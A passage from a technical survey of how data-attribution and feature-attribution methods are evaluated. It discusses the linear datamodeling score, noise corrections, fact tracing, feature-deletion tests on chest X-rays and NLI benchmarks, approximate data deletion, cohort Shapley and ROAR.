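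where $\theta(S_j)$ are the parameters after training on subset $S_j$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The procedure takes 500 training runs, but the same models serve for every query and every attribution method. A top-k removal test needs new runs for each of them.

Step 3 assumes additivity: the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues point out that nearly all attribution methods assume this. Shapley values and datamodels are additive by definition, and influence functions are additive because they use a first-order approximation.

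When additivity holds, the ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size equals the correlation between the individual scores and the individual effects. In the loan example, 0.67 is also the correlation between B's four scores and the four true drops. This lets a few hundred training runs test 50,000 scores without 50,000 leave-one-out experiments. Like the correlation between individual scores and effects, the LDS doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, so a good LDS doesn't show that a sample with a positive score helped.

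In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report scores for four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates this from a few saved checkpoints, scored 0.387. An EK-FAC influence function scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which also compresses the gradients, scored 0.184. All four methods make predictions by adding up scores for individual training examples, so additivity cannot explain why the other three did worse than MAGIC in this setting. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of training, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

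### Training noise

Two models trained on the same subset can give different outputs, because the initial weights or the order of the data differ. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this lowers the measured correlation. The noise is independent of the attribution scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. It does increase the variance of the outputs, and averaging over $R$ seeds divides the extra variance by $R$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

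$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with noise-free outputs and $\lambda$ is the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula holds for ordinary correlation. Vary and colleagues convert the result to rank correlation by assuming that scores and outputs are jointly Gaussian, and in their tests the two kinds of correlation differed by about 0.02 at most.

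They estimated $\lambda$ for a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI (a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question), and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. The last three columns apply the formula to a true correlation of 0.50:

| Dataset | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
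| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the seed causes more than three times as much variance as the choice of which half of the data to train on. The two language models are less noisy, probably because they start from fixed pretrained weights.

Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. With one seed, scores of 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on QNLI can reflect equally good attributions. Drawing more subsets doesn't help, because the formula holds for any number of subsets. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer, because for any one query the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor.

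The formula also explains why testers delete half the data instead of single samples. If effects add up, deleting random halves of 50,000 samples produces about 12,500 times as much variance in the output as deleting single samples. With the same training noise, $\lambda$ for single deletions on CIFAR-10 would be about 43,000, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.005 with five seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SOURCE, reports such a drop. Its LDS results were fairly stable across subset sizes, but the correlations of all methods fell sharply when each subset left out only one sample.

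Testers may delete subsets even when the claim is about single samples. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate how removing one sample from one update changes the final result of reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. They check the estimates with LDS and report scores of 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, a simpler method based on gradients. Applying these scores to the claim about one sample relies on the assumption that the effects of single samples add up.

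### Correcting for the noise

Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this kind of measurement error in 1904, and Vary and colleagues apply it to LDS. They train at least two models with different seeds on each subset and estimate the noise variance from the differences between their outputs. They subtract the noise's share from the variance of the averaged outputs before computing the correlation. At the CIFAR-10 median, noise makes the variance of outputs averaged over two seeds about 2.7 times that of the signal.

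Without the correction, a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more seeds, which reduce the noise, and more subsets, which make the correlation more precise. Vary and colleagues prove error bounds with and without the correction. Halving the bound takes eight times as many training runs without it but only four times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction left much less bias than 20 seeds without it. Researchers can add the expected noise back to compare their results with published five-seed scores. This reproduced the five-seed LDS equally accurately with half to a fifth as many retrainings.

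To keep the estimates stable, the experiments use a floor of a quarter of the measured variance for the corrected variance. With two seeds, this floor can leave some attenuation uncorrected for very noisy queries, those with $\lambda$ above 6. This threshold is less than twice the median $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10.

Using few subsets creates a second bias. The expected error of a rank correlation from $M$ subsets is

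$$\frac{3(\tau_K-\rho)}{M+1}$$

where $\tau_K$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is usually closer to zero than the rank correlation $\rho$, so the measured LDS comes out too low. For Gaussian data with a true rank correlation of 0.50, the shortfall is 0.04 with 10 subsets and about 0.005 with 100. Averaging over 2,000 queries reduces random error but not this bias. On CIFAR-10, removing it made 32 subsets as accurate as 96.

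The attribution scores also contain noise, because most methods compute them from one randomly trained model. Averaging scores over several models raises the LDS. EK-FAC scored 0.257 in the comparison by Quirke and colleagues, and 0.464 on GPT-2 and WikiText-2 when Vary and colleagues averaged over ten models, although other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed to the increase. Scores from two models are usually enough for them to predict the gain from averaging. But the evaluation should include this noise if the developer will use scores from a single model, unlike the noise in the tester's retrained models, which the attribution method does not cause.

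Even a corrected LDS measures only how well a method predicts the average result of a training procedure. On CIFAR-10, where the random seed matters more than which half of the training data is used, a method could predict that average well and still explain little about why one particular model gave its answer.

### Disagreement with top-k removal

A method can have a high LDS and still miss the samples that matter most. Suppose 100 of 50,000 training samples each raise the margin on a query by 1 unit. Of the other 49,900, half raise it by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1. Method X scores the small effects correctly but gives the 100 important samples a score of zero. Method Y scores the 100 correctly and gives the others zero.

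| Method | Correlation over random halves | Margin lost by deleting the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.91 | 10 |
| Y | 0.41 | 100 |

The small effects produce five-sixths of the variance between random halves because there are so many of them. X therefore scores higher on LDS, and it suits a developer who wants to know whether a model will still work after losing a random part of its data. Y scores higher on top-k removal and suits someone looking for the few samples most responsible for one prediction.

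Bae and colleagues ran both tests on real data. When they averaged attribution scores over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10. In the removal test, with 100 queries per dataset, removing the samples chosen with SOURCE flipped more predictions than removing those chosen with the other methods, including on CIFAR-10. The ranking reversed on only this one dataset, but someone choosing a method for CIFAR-10 would have picked a different one depending on the test.

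In other experiments the two kinds of test agree. Li and colleagues compared LDS with the tail-patch score, which measures how much a finished model improves on a query after a little extra training on the top-ranked samples. The two scores rose together across attribution methods, except for RepSim, which ranks samples by the similarity of the model's internal representations. They conclude that tail-patch can replace LDS for models too large to retrain. This calls for caution, because a new method might be an exception like RepSim.

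### Objections to LDS

Some researchers reject LDS altogether. Serrà and colleagues cite earlier papers for "a large number of issues discouraging its use" and consider their own leave-k-out test the only reliable one for diffusion models.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* makes a more specific objection.<br>

LDS uses only the sum of the individual scores, so it does not measure how well a method predicts joint effects, as this 2026 paper points out. Two methods with the same individual scores get the same LDS even if their predictions for groups differ.

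The most practical objection to this test is the amount of computation it requires. The software from Quirke and colleagues computes LDS for models that developers can retrain hundreds of times. For larger models, it provides a set of synthetic facts and measures how well an attribution method retrieves the documents that imply each fact.

### Fact tracing

Fact tracing tests an attribution method without deleting any data. The tester fine-tunes a language model on documents, picks a fact that the model learned from them, and checks whether the method ranks the documents stating that fact above the rest.

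Park and colleagues tested their method, TRAK, on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of short abstracts labelled with the facts they express. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct abstract always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct abstract always comes second. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn scored 0.09, but BM25, which matches words without using the model, scored 0.77.

Park and colleagues then checked the benchmark with a removal test. For 50 queries that the model had answered correctly, they deleted one set of abstracts at a time and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy fell by 34% without the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest, by 10% without those that BM25 ranked highest, and by only 12% without those labelled as stating the facts. The model could evidently learn many of the answers from other text. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine facts, such as that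 the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, or pick up patterns of wording, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it answer a question about Korea. Fact-tracing benchmarks on real text therefore measure how well a method finds documents that support an answer, which may not be the documents that caused the model to give it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid this problem with invented facts. In one task, they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which returns one fixed value. Only those documents could have taught the model these values. If N documents state a fact, the method's score is the fraction of those documents that appear in its top N.

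TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names, so even on this test a method can succeed without using the model.

The decline with repetition, which Yu and colleagues treat as a failure of attribution, is certainly a failure to find the sources. But when 50 documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them should change very little, so scores near zero can be accurate estimates of leave-one-out effects even though they would count as wrong under fact tracing.

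Part of the decline comes from the gradients. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of its usual training loss contains a factor of $1-p$, which is close to zero when the model is confident. Yu and colleagues remove this factor by taking the gradient of the token's log-odds instead, and they score each document by only its about ten highest-scoring tokens. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

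They also tested the changes by deleting documents from FTRACE-TREX and retraining. At the largest deletion, using log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The new scores were therefore better at finding documents the model had depended on, as well as documents that state the right fact.

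## Deleting the samples that carry a feature

Deleting samples can also test a claim about a feature. The tester chooses samples because they contain the feature, not because an attribution method ranked them highly. The first section's chest-drain example works this way. Every input is an unedited X-ray, so the test avoids the out-of-distribution inputs that affect deletion curves.

### Chest drains

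Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the errors of a public classifier trained on CXR14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, and saw that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked which test X-rays showed a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* reports an AUC of 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflects performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

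The paper also reports that 90% of the classifier's positive calls were right for the cases with drains, compared with 60% for those without. This gap is weaker evidence because the share of correct positive calls rises with the share of patients who have the condition, and pneumothorax is presumably much more common among patients with drains. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, but it does depend on which X-rays without pneumothorax the tester keeps for comparison. If both subsets had used the same X-rays for comparison, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77, about 0.91. The reported 0.87 suggests that the comparisons differed in more than the drains.

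In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. The existing drain annotations covered only X-rays with pneumothorax, so they trained a separate network to find drains in the others. Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better when drains were present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose.

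Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, looked only at small pneumothoraces, the quarter of cases that covered the least area. Of these, 457 had a chest tube (another name for a drain) and 138 did not. They tested eight models pretrained on large image collections and one, SegFormer, that they trained from scratch. Each model had two tasks: detecting the pneumothorax and outlining it. The table gives the share of cases detected and the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one, for four of the models after fine-tuning:

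| Model | Detected, tube | Detected, no tube | Dice, tube | Dice, no tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.922 | 0.586 | 0.247 | 0.279 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.964 | 0.720 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.944 | 0.379 | 0.240 | 0.266 |
| SegFormer | 0.911 | 0.464 | 0.248 | 0.308 |

Before fine-tuning, the eight pretrained models detected between 44% and 58% of the cases without a tube. The paper's description of this as no better than random guessing is too harsh, because a random guesser that detected half of the cases would also raise false alarms for half of the patients without pneumothorax. Ark+ had an overall AUC of 0.964, so its false-alarm rate was almost certainly much lower. The gap between cases with and without a tube is still very large, even allowing for the small number without one.

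### Are the remaining cases harder?

A classifier that ignores drains could also do worse on cases without them if those cases are harder to see. Doctors might, for instance, leave the smallest pneumothoraces undrained. The data from Li, Dapamede and colleagues count against this explanation. Drains were slightly more common among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces (77%) than among the largest (71%), perhaps because a drain shrinks the pneumothorax. All nine fine-tuned models also outlined the pneumothorax slightly better when there was no drain. The researchers conclude that a drain helps a model detect a pneumothorax but not find its edge. The outlining results also suggest that cases without drains were no harder to see, although all the Dice scores were low.

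X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax provide another check. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had one. The difficulty of detecting a pneumothorax cannot explain higher confidence in patients who don't have one. Some of these patients may have had one recently, though, and their X-rays may still show other traces of it. Patients with drains may also have more tubes and monitoring wires, and removing their X-rays removes these features along with the drains.

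### Examples a model can guess

The feature can also be a clue in the wording of a test question. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, and they often took shortcuts, such as using words like "nobody" to contradict a premise and general words like "outdoors" to write a hypothesis that followed from it.

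Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They then called the examples it got right "easy" and the rest "hard", and scored three ordinary inference models, which read both sentences, on each subset. These are the accuracies in percent, with the last two columns from MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text:

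| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop in accuracy is evidence that they rely on these clues to some extent, but their remaining accuracy limits how large that reliance can be. By definition, the hypothesis-only classifier is wrong on every hard example, so a model that used only the same clues would score 0% there. The three models scored about 70% on SNLI's hard examples, so they must also have used other information.

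Selecting the examples a classifier gets wrong also selects mislabeled examples. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and the hypothesis-only classifier agrees with one in five of them. If a third of the examples are hard, about 12% of those have wrong labels, compared with 1.5% of the easy ones. A model that always gave the true answer would then score 88% on the hard examples and 98.5% on the easy ones, even if it used no clues in the hypothesis.

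Removing examples can create a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a tester deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", the remaining examples with "no" belong to the other two classes, so the word now indicates that the label is not contradiction. They suggest balancing the clues across labels instead of deleting examples. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on examples written by language models.

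Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, apply the design to models that answer questions about videos, and add a random-removal control. In VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about filmed rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. The researchers wrote filters that removed 54% of the questions, using only statistics of the answers. They then scored a model, fine-tuned on similar questions, with and without the video:

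| Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The filters targeted questions that a model can guess, so the lower score without video is unsurprising. The wider gap is more informative, because the gap stayed at 12.4 on average when the researchers removed 54% of the questions at random. The widening therefore depends on which questions they removed. However, the filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. An automated filter that worked within each question type widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7, but still more than random removal did.

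### Matched comparisons

Removing random samples controls for the number of deleted samples, but not for differences between the samples that remain. The usual solution is to compare groups that are alike in everything but the feature, as far as the data allow. *Slicing Through Bias* does this for an accuracy gap between men and women by comparing them again on test sets where drains are equally common in both sexes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws the same combinations of diagnosis and label for every demographic group, so a gap cannot come from one group having more cases of a difficult diagnosis.

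A statistical model can make the adjustment when the groups overlap in many ways. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studies missed abnormalities in mammograms. Architectural distortion, an abnormal pattern in the breast tissue, still raised the risk of a miss after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses.

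Matching can itself make the test harder. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) tested whether a classifier detects disease or only recognizes patients who are likely to have it. They trained text classifiers to predict each X-ray label from the patient's earlier discharge summaries, then paired each positive X-ray with a negative one that had nearly the same predicted risk. An image classifier that recognized only this risk would have an AUC of about 0.5 on the pairs. The actual AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 to 0.722.

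The pairing kept nearly all the positive X-rays but only those negative ones that came from high-risk patients. These patients may have other problems that look like the disease, so part of the drop could reflect harder images. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second method that keeps every X-ray and changes how much it counts:

$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y\mid C=c)}$$

Here $y$ is the label and $c$ the predicted risk. If 5% of all patients have the disease, a patient who has it gets a weight of 0.1 if their predicted risk was 50%, and 5 if it was 1%. With these weights, the earlier records no longer predict the label. The AUC fell for all 13 labels, but by less than with pairing, and the drop was statistically significant for only six. The smaller drop fits their suspicion that the paired negatives were unusually hard, and they say their analysis cannot rule out difficulty as the cause.

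### Deleting the training samples that carry a feature

When the tester deletes training samples instead, the claim concerns where the model learned a feature. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, built such a test for methods that try to remove the effect of certain samples without retraining the model, for instance when users ask a company to delete their data. Their feature injection test for logistic regression has four steps:

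1. Choose k training samples from the positive class.
2. Add a column that is 1 for these samples and 0 for all others.
3. Train the model and record the weight $w_*$ that it gives the new column.
4. Apply the deletion method to the k samples and divide the column's new weight by $w_*$.

A result of 0 means the method removed the feature completely, and 1 means it changed nothing. Full retraining gives exactly 0. Without the k samples, the new column is 0 in every row, so its weight has no effect on any prediction. Training penalizes large weights, which pushes this weight to 0.

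Influence functions do badly on this test, and a linear regression with the injected column as its only feature shows why. If the k samples have the label 1, training minimizes

$$\frac{k}{2}(w-1)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best weight is $w_*=k/(k+\lambda)$. After the deletion, only the penalty remains, and its slope at $w_*$ is $\lambda w_*$. The influence method divides this slope by the curvature of the original loss, $k+\lambda$, and subtracts the result:

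$$w_{\text{inf}}=w_*-\frac{\lambda w_*}{k+\lambda}=w_*\,\frac{k}{k+\lambda}$$

With $k=50$ and $\lambda=1$, the test result is 0.98, so the method removes only 2% of the weight. Using the correct curvature after the deletion, which is $\lambda$ alone, would bring the weight to 0. The error is large because the deleted samples supplied almost all the curvature in this direction.

Izzo and colleagues' own method, the projective residual update, calculates what a retrained model would predict for the deleted samples and moves the weights towards those predictions. It can move them only in directions that are combinations of the deleted samples. These are the median results for logistic regression on simulated data with 5,000 samples and 1,000 features, in the sparsest setting they tested:

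| Samples deleted | Influence method | Projective residual update |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

The new method needs sparse data so that combinations of the deleted samples can isolate the injected column. In the densest setting, it left 71% of the weight after 100 deletions. On Yelp reviews, the influence method came closer to the retrained model's weights overall, but it failed to remove the injected feature when larger groups of reviews were deleted. A method can therefore have a small average error and still fail to remove the feature that a user wanted the model to forget.

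The score of 0 after full retraining shows that the model learned the feature only from the deleted samples, but not how much the feature contributed to any prediction. In a linear model, a feature contributes its weight times its value. The injected column is 0 for every sample outside the chosen group, so it contributes nothing to their predictions, however large its weight. The score also doesn't show the size of the weight, because it is a ratio. A weight that falls from 5 to 0 and one that falls from 0.01 to 0 both score 0, although only the larger one could have changed many predictions.

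The answer is also clear only because the feature is artificial. A classifier trained without any X-rays that show drains could still learn to recognize treated patients from other signs of treatment. Deleting those X-rays would also remove most of the pneumothorax class, which would affect class balance as described earlier.

### Keeping only similar rows

Cohort Shapley removes rows to calculate a feature attribution. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) developed it in *Variable importance without impossible data* because other methods combine values from different people and can produce impossible combinations, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. They also cite an attack in which a model that is unfair to real people appears fair when explained with LIME or SHAP, because it behaves well on the artificial inputs that these methods create.

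In cohort Shapley, a feature counts as known when only the rows similar to the target on that feature remain. For a target row $t$ and a set of known features $u$, the remaining rows form the cohort $C_t(u)$. The value of knowing $u$ is the model's average prediction over the cohort:

$$\nu(u)=\operatorname{mean}\{\,f(x_i) : i\in C_t(u)\,\}$$

When no features are known, the cohort is the whole dataset. Each feature that becomes known removes the rows whose value for that feature differs from the target's, and the Shapley formula uses the resulting changes to assign credit to each feature.

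In the small table from the first section, columns a and b both equal the label, and the model uses only a. Suppose we use cohort Shapley to explain the prediction for a row with a = b = 1. The average prediction over all rows is 0.5. Keeping only the rows with a = 1 raises the average to 1, and then also requiring b = 1 changes nothing, so a gets all the credit. If b comes first, b gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each column 0.25. Cohort Shapley therefore gives b as much credit as a, although overwriting b correctly showed that the model doesn't use it.

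Weaker relationships produce less false credit. Mase and colleagues give an example with three binary features and the model $f = x_1 - 2x_2$, which does not use $x_3$. If all eight combinations are equally common, $x_3$ gets no credit. If the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs, $x_3$ gets 2/63, or about 0.03, for the target (0, 0, 0). The average prediction is −3/7 over the seven remaining rows but −1/3 over the three with $x_3 = 0$, so knowing $x_3$ changes the average.

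Mase and colleagues want this property for studies of fairness. They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The tool doesn't take race as an input, and outsiders have only its predictions, which are all that cohort Shapley needs. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida, the method attributed an increase in predicted risk to race for every Black defendant and a decrease for every White one. Race is therefore associated with the predictions, presumably through inputs such as prior arrests. Mase and colleagues think the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

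The same credit would mislead the loan applicants discussed earlier. Hama and colleagues cite a critique that calls this a catch-22, because allowing credit for unused features and forbidding it both cause problems. Including a close substitute for race can also hide discrimination, because race would then share its credit with the substitute and look less important than it is.

The results also depend on what counts as similar. For numerical features, the user must choose a range, and narrow ranges leave few rows. If five independent features each had five equally common levels, a cohort that matched the target on all five would contain about two of the 5,278 defendants. The method therefore suits tables with a few coarse columns much better than photographs, because hardly any two photographs match on more than a handful of pixels.

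## Checking the tests where the right answer is known

Researchers check whether a removal test judges explanations correctly by planting important features or samples in the data and seeing whether the test favours a ranking that puts them first. A test that fails this check is suspect, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on natural data, where more features carry the same information and no signal is as clear as a planted one.

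### ROAR on sixteen columns

Before running ROAR on photographs, Hooker and colleagues tried it on an artificial table with 16 columns. They generated each row $x$ and its label $y$ as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random, while $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 weights. Only the first four weights in $a$ are nonzero, so only those four columns contain $z$, which determines the label. Every column contains $\eta$, which is unrelated to the label and about ten times as strong as $z$.

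They fitted a least-squares model and compared a correct ranking, a random one and the correct one reversed. The reversed ranking first deletes the 12 columns that don't contain $z$. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until those 12 columns (75%) were gone, as it should for the worst possible ranking. The correct ranking removes all information about the label within the first 25%, so accuracy can only be at chance after that. A random ranking falls in between, since after 75% deletion it still leaves at least one of the four informative columns about 73% of the time.

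Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the reversed ranking. Hooker and colleagues count this as an error, because it makes a completely wrong ranking look good. But the formula suggests that the model does use the other 12 columns. Suppose one column is $z + \eta$ and another is just $\eta$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $z$ exactly, so a good model uses both, although the second column alone contains no information about the label. Setting the second column to zero ruins the prediction. The least-squares model uses the 12 columns in the same way, unless $a$ and $d$ happen to be at right angles. After retraining, the model can cancel $\eta$ using only the four informative columns, so accuracy stays high.

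The "correct" ranking is therefore correct for the data but not for the fitted model, and each test gave a reasonable result for what it measures. The check also compared only the best ranking, a random one and the worst. In practice, people use ROAR to compare methods that all make some mistakes, which is harder.

### Why planting the features is not enough

A network trained on planted features may not use all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class. Each image had a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge, and either shape was enough to identify the class. The network reached 100% accuracy. When shown the shapes separately, it classified both edge shapes correctly but only one of the two central shapes, no better than guessing. An attribution that highlighted only the edge shape would have been right about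 this network, but a test that assumed the network used both shapes would have marked it wrong.

The claim that the network completely ignored the centre is a little too strong, because it is based on only two images, and splitting them is itself a removal test on unfamiliar inputs. The general point doesn't depend on this experiment, though, since a model could also reach 100% accuracy with either column of the small table in the first section.

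Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of each target colour in an image with four coloured patches and picks the most common target colour. Pixels of the winning colour count for the prediction, pixels of the other target colours count against it, and the background has no effect, so the correct attribution is known from the design. They also added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unusual inputs.

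The background colour is a very dark grey (20 in each colour channel). The removal tests overwrite pixels with black, which looks almost the same but is unfamiliar to the network. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they matched the correct attribution, then ranked them again by three removal tests. These were insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which works like faithfulness correlation. The table shows the rank correlations with the correct order. The recalculated values come from the rankings in the paper's appendix, because those rankings don't match the correlations the paper reports.

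| Effect of unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic output, reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Erratic output, recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| No erratic output, reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| No erratic output, recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Either way, the removal tests agree better with the correct order of the methods when unfamiliar colours don't disturb the network. This supports the worry about distribution shift, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the correct order was defined differently for the two networks. The erratic network's order reflects only how well each method found the pixels that supported the prediction, while the other network's order also reflects how well it found the pixels that counted against the prediction. If both networks' removal scores are compared with the order that includes both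 kinds of pixels, the erratic network's correlations become 0.50, 0.67 and 0.40, and most of the difference between the networks disappears.

A second hand-built network gave near-perfect agreement, between 0.94 and 1.00. It counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Deleting 30 white pixels would leave the output unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues modified the tests to delete one pixel at a time and count the steps at which the output changed. That count equals the number of white pixels deleted. The modified tests therefore come close to measuring the correct answer directly, and their success is little evidence that the ordinary versions work.

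Decision trees also show what a model uses, because anyone can read off which pixels the tree checks to make a prediction. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, then scored the trees' own explanations with four removal tests, including faithfulness correlation. Because these explanations are exact, they should get perfect scores, but even the best test was 30% off. The researchers conclude that these tests are too unreliable for real use.

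Some of the error may lie in the explanations. They identify the right set of pixels, but weight each pixel by how well it helped to split the training data, which can differ from how much the prediction changes when the pixel is overwritten. Two of the four tests correlate the weights with these changes, so even if those tests worked perfectly, they could give the explanations low results.

### Ground truth and ROAR on tables

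In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) compared five attribution methods on artificial tables with known answers and then on real tables with ROAR. Each artificial table had 5,000 rows and 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the label. In the linear task, each class's score was a weighted sum of five columns. The sparse task used formulas such as $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, and the interaction task relied mainly on products of columns. The label was the class with the highest score after adding noise. Katakam used these formulas to calculate each column's true share for each row, then correlated those shares with the attributions. The ROAR score is the area under the accuracy curve as the share of deleted columns rises from 0 to 50%, so lower is better.

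| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | ROAR, income | ROAR, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, comes first on all three artificial tasks but last in ROAR on the income data. LIME comes last on two of the artificial tasks but first in ROAR on the credit data. These reversals can't show that ROAR is wrong, because Katakam didn't run ROAR on the artificial tables and the real datasets may suit different methods.

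The ROAR differences are also tiny. Dividing the areas by 0.5 gives an average accuracy of 78.8 to 80.1% on the income data, compared with 81.5% before any deletion. On the credit data, the full model's accuracy was 77.4%, but about 78% of customers did not default. Predicting "no default" for everyone would therefore do slightly better, which makes accuracy a poor measure of lost information there. Katakam included no random order either, so it is unclear whether any of the five rankings is better than a random one on these two datasets.

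According to Katakam, the results reverse because the artificial tasks score each row's explanation separately, while this version of ROAR averages the attributions over all rows and deletes the same columns from every row. Averaging can hide a lot of error. On the sparse task, LIME gave 62% of its total score to the 15 irrelevant columns, but each of them got only about 4%, compared with nearly 8% for each relevant column. Its average ranking would probably still put most of the relevant columns first.

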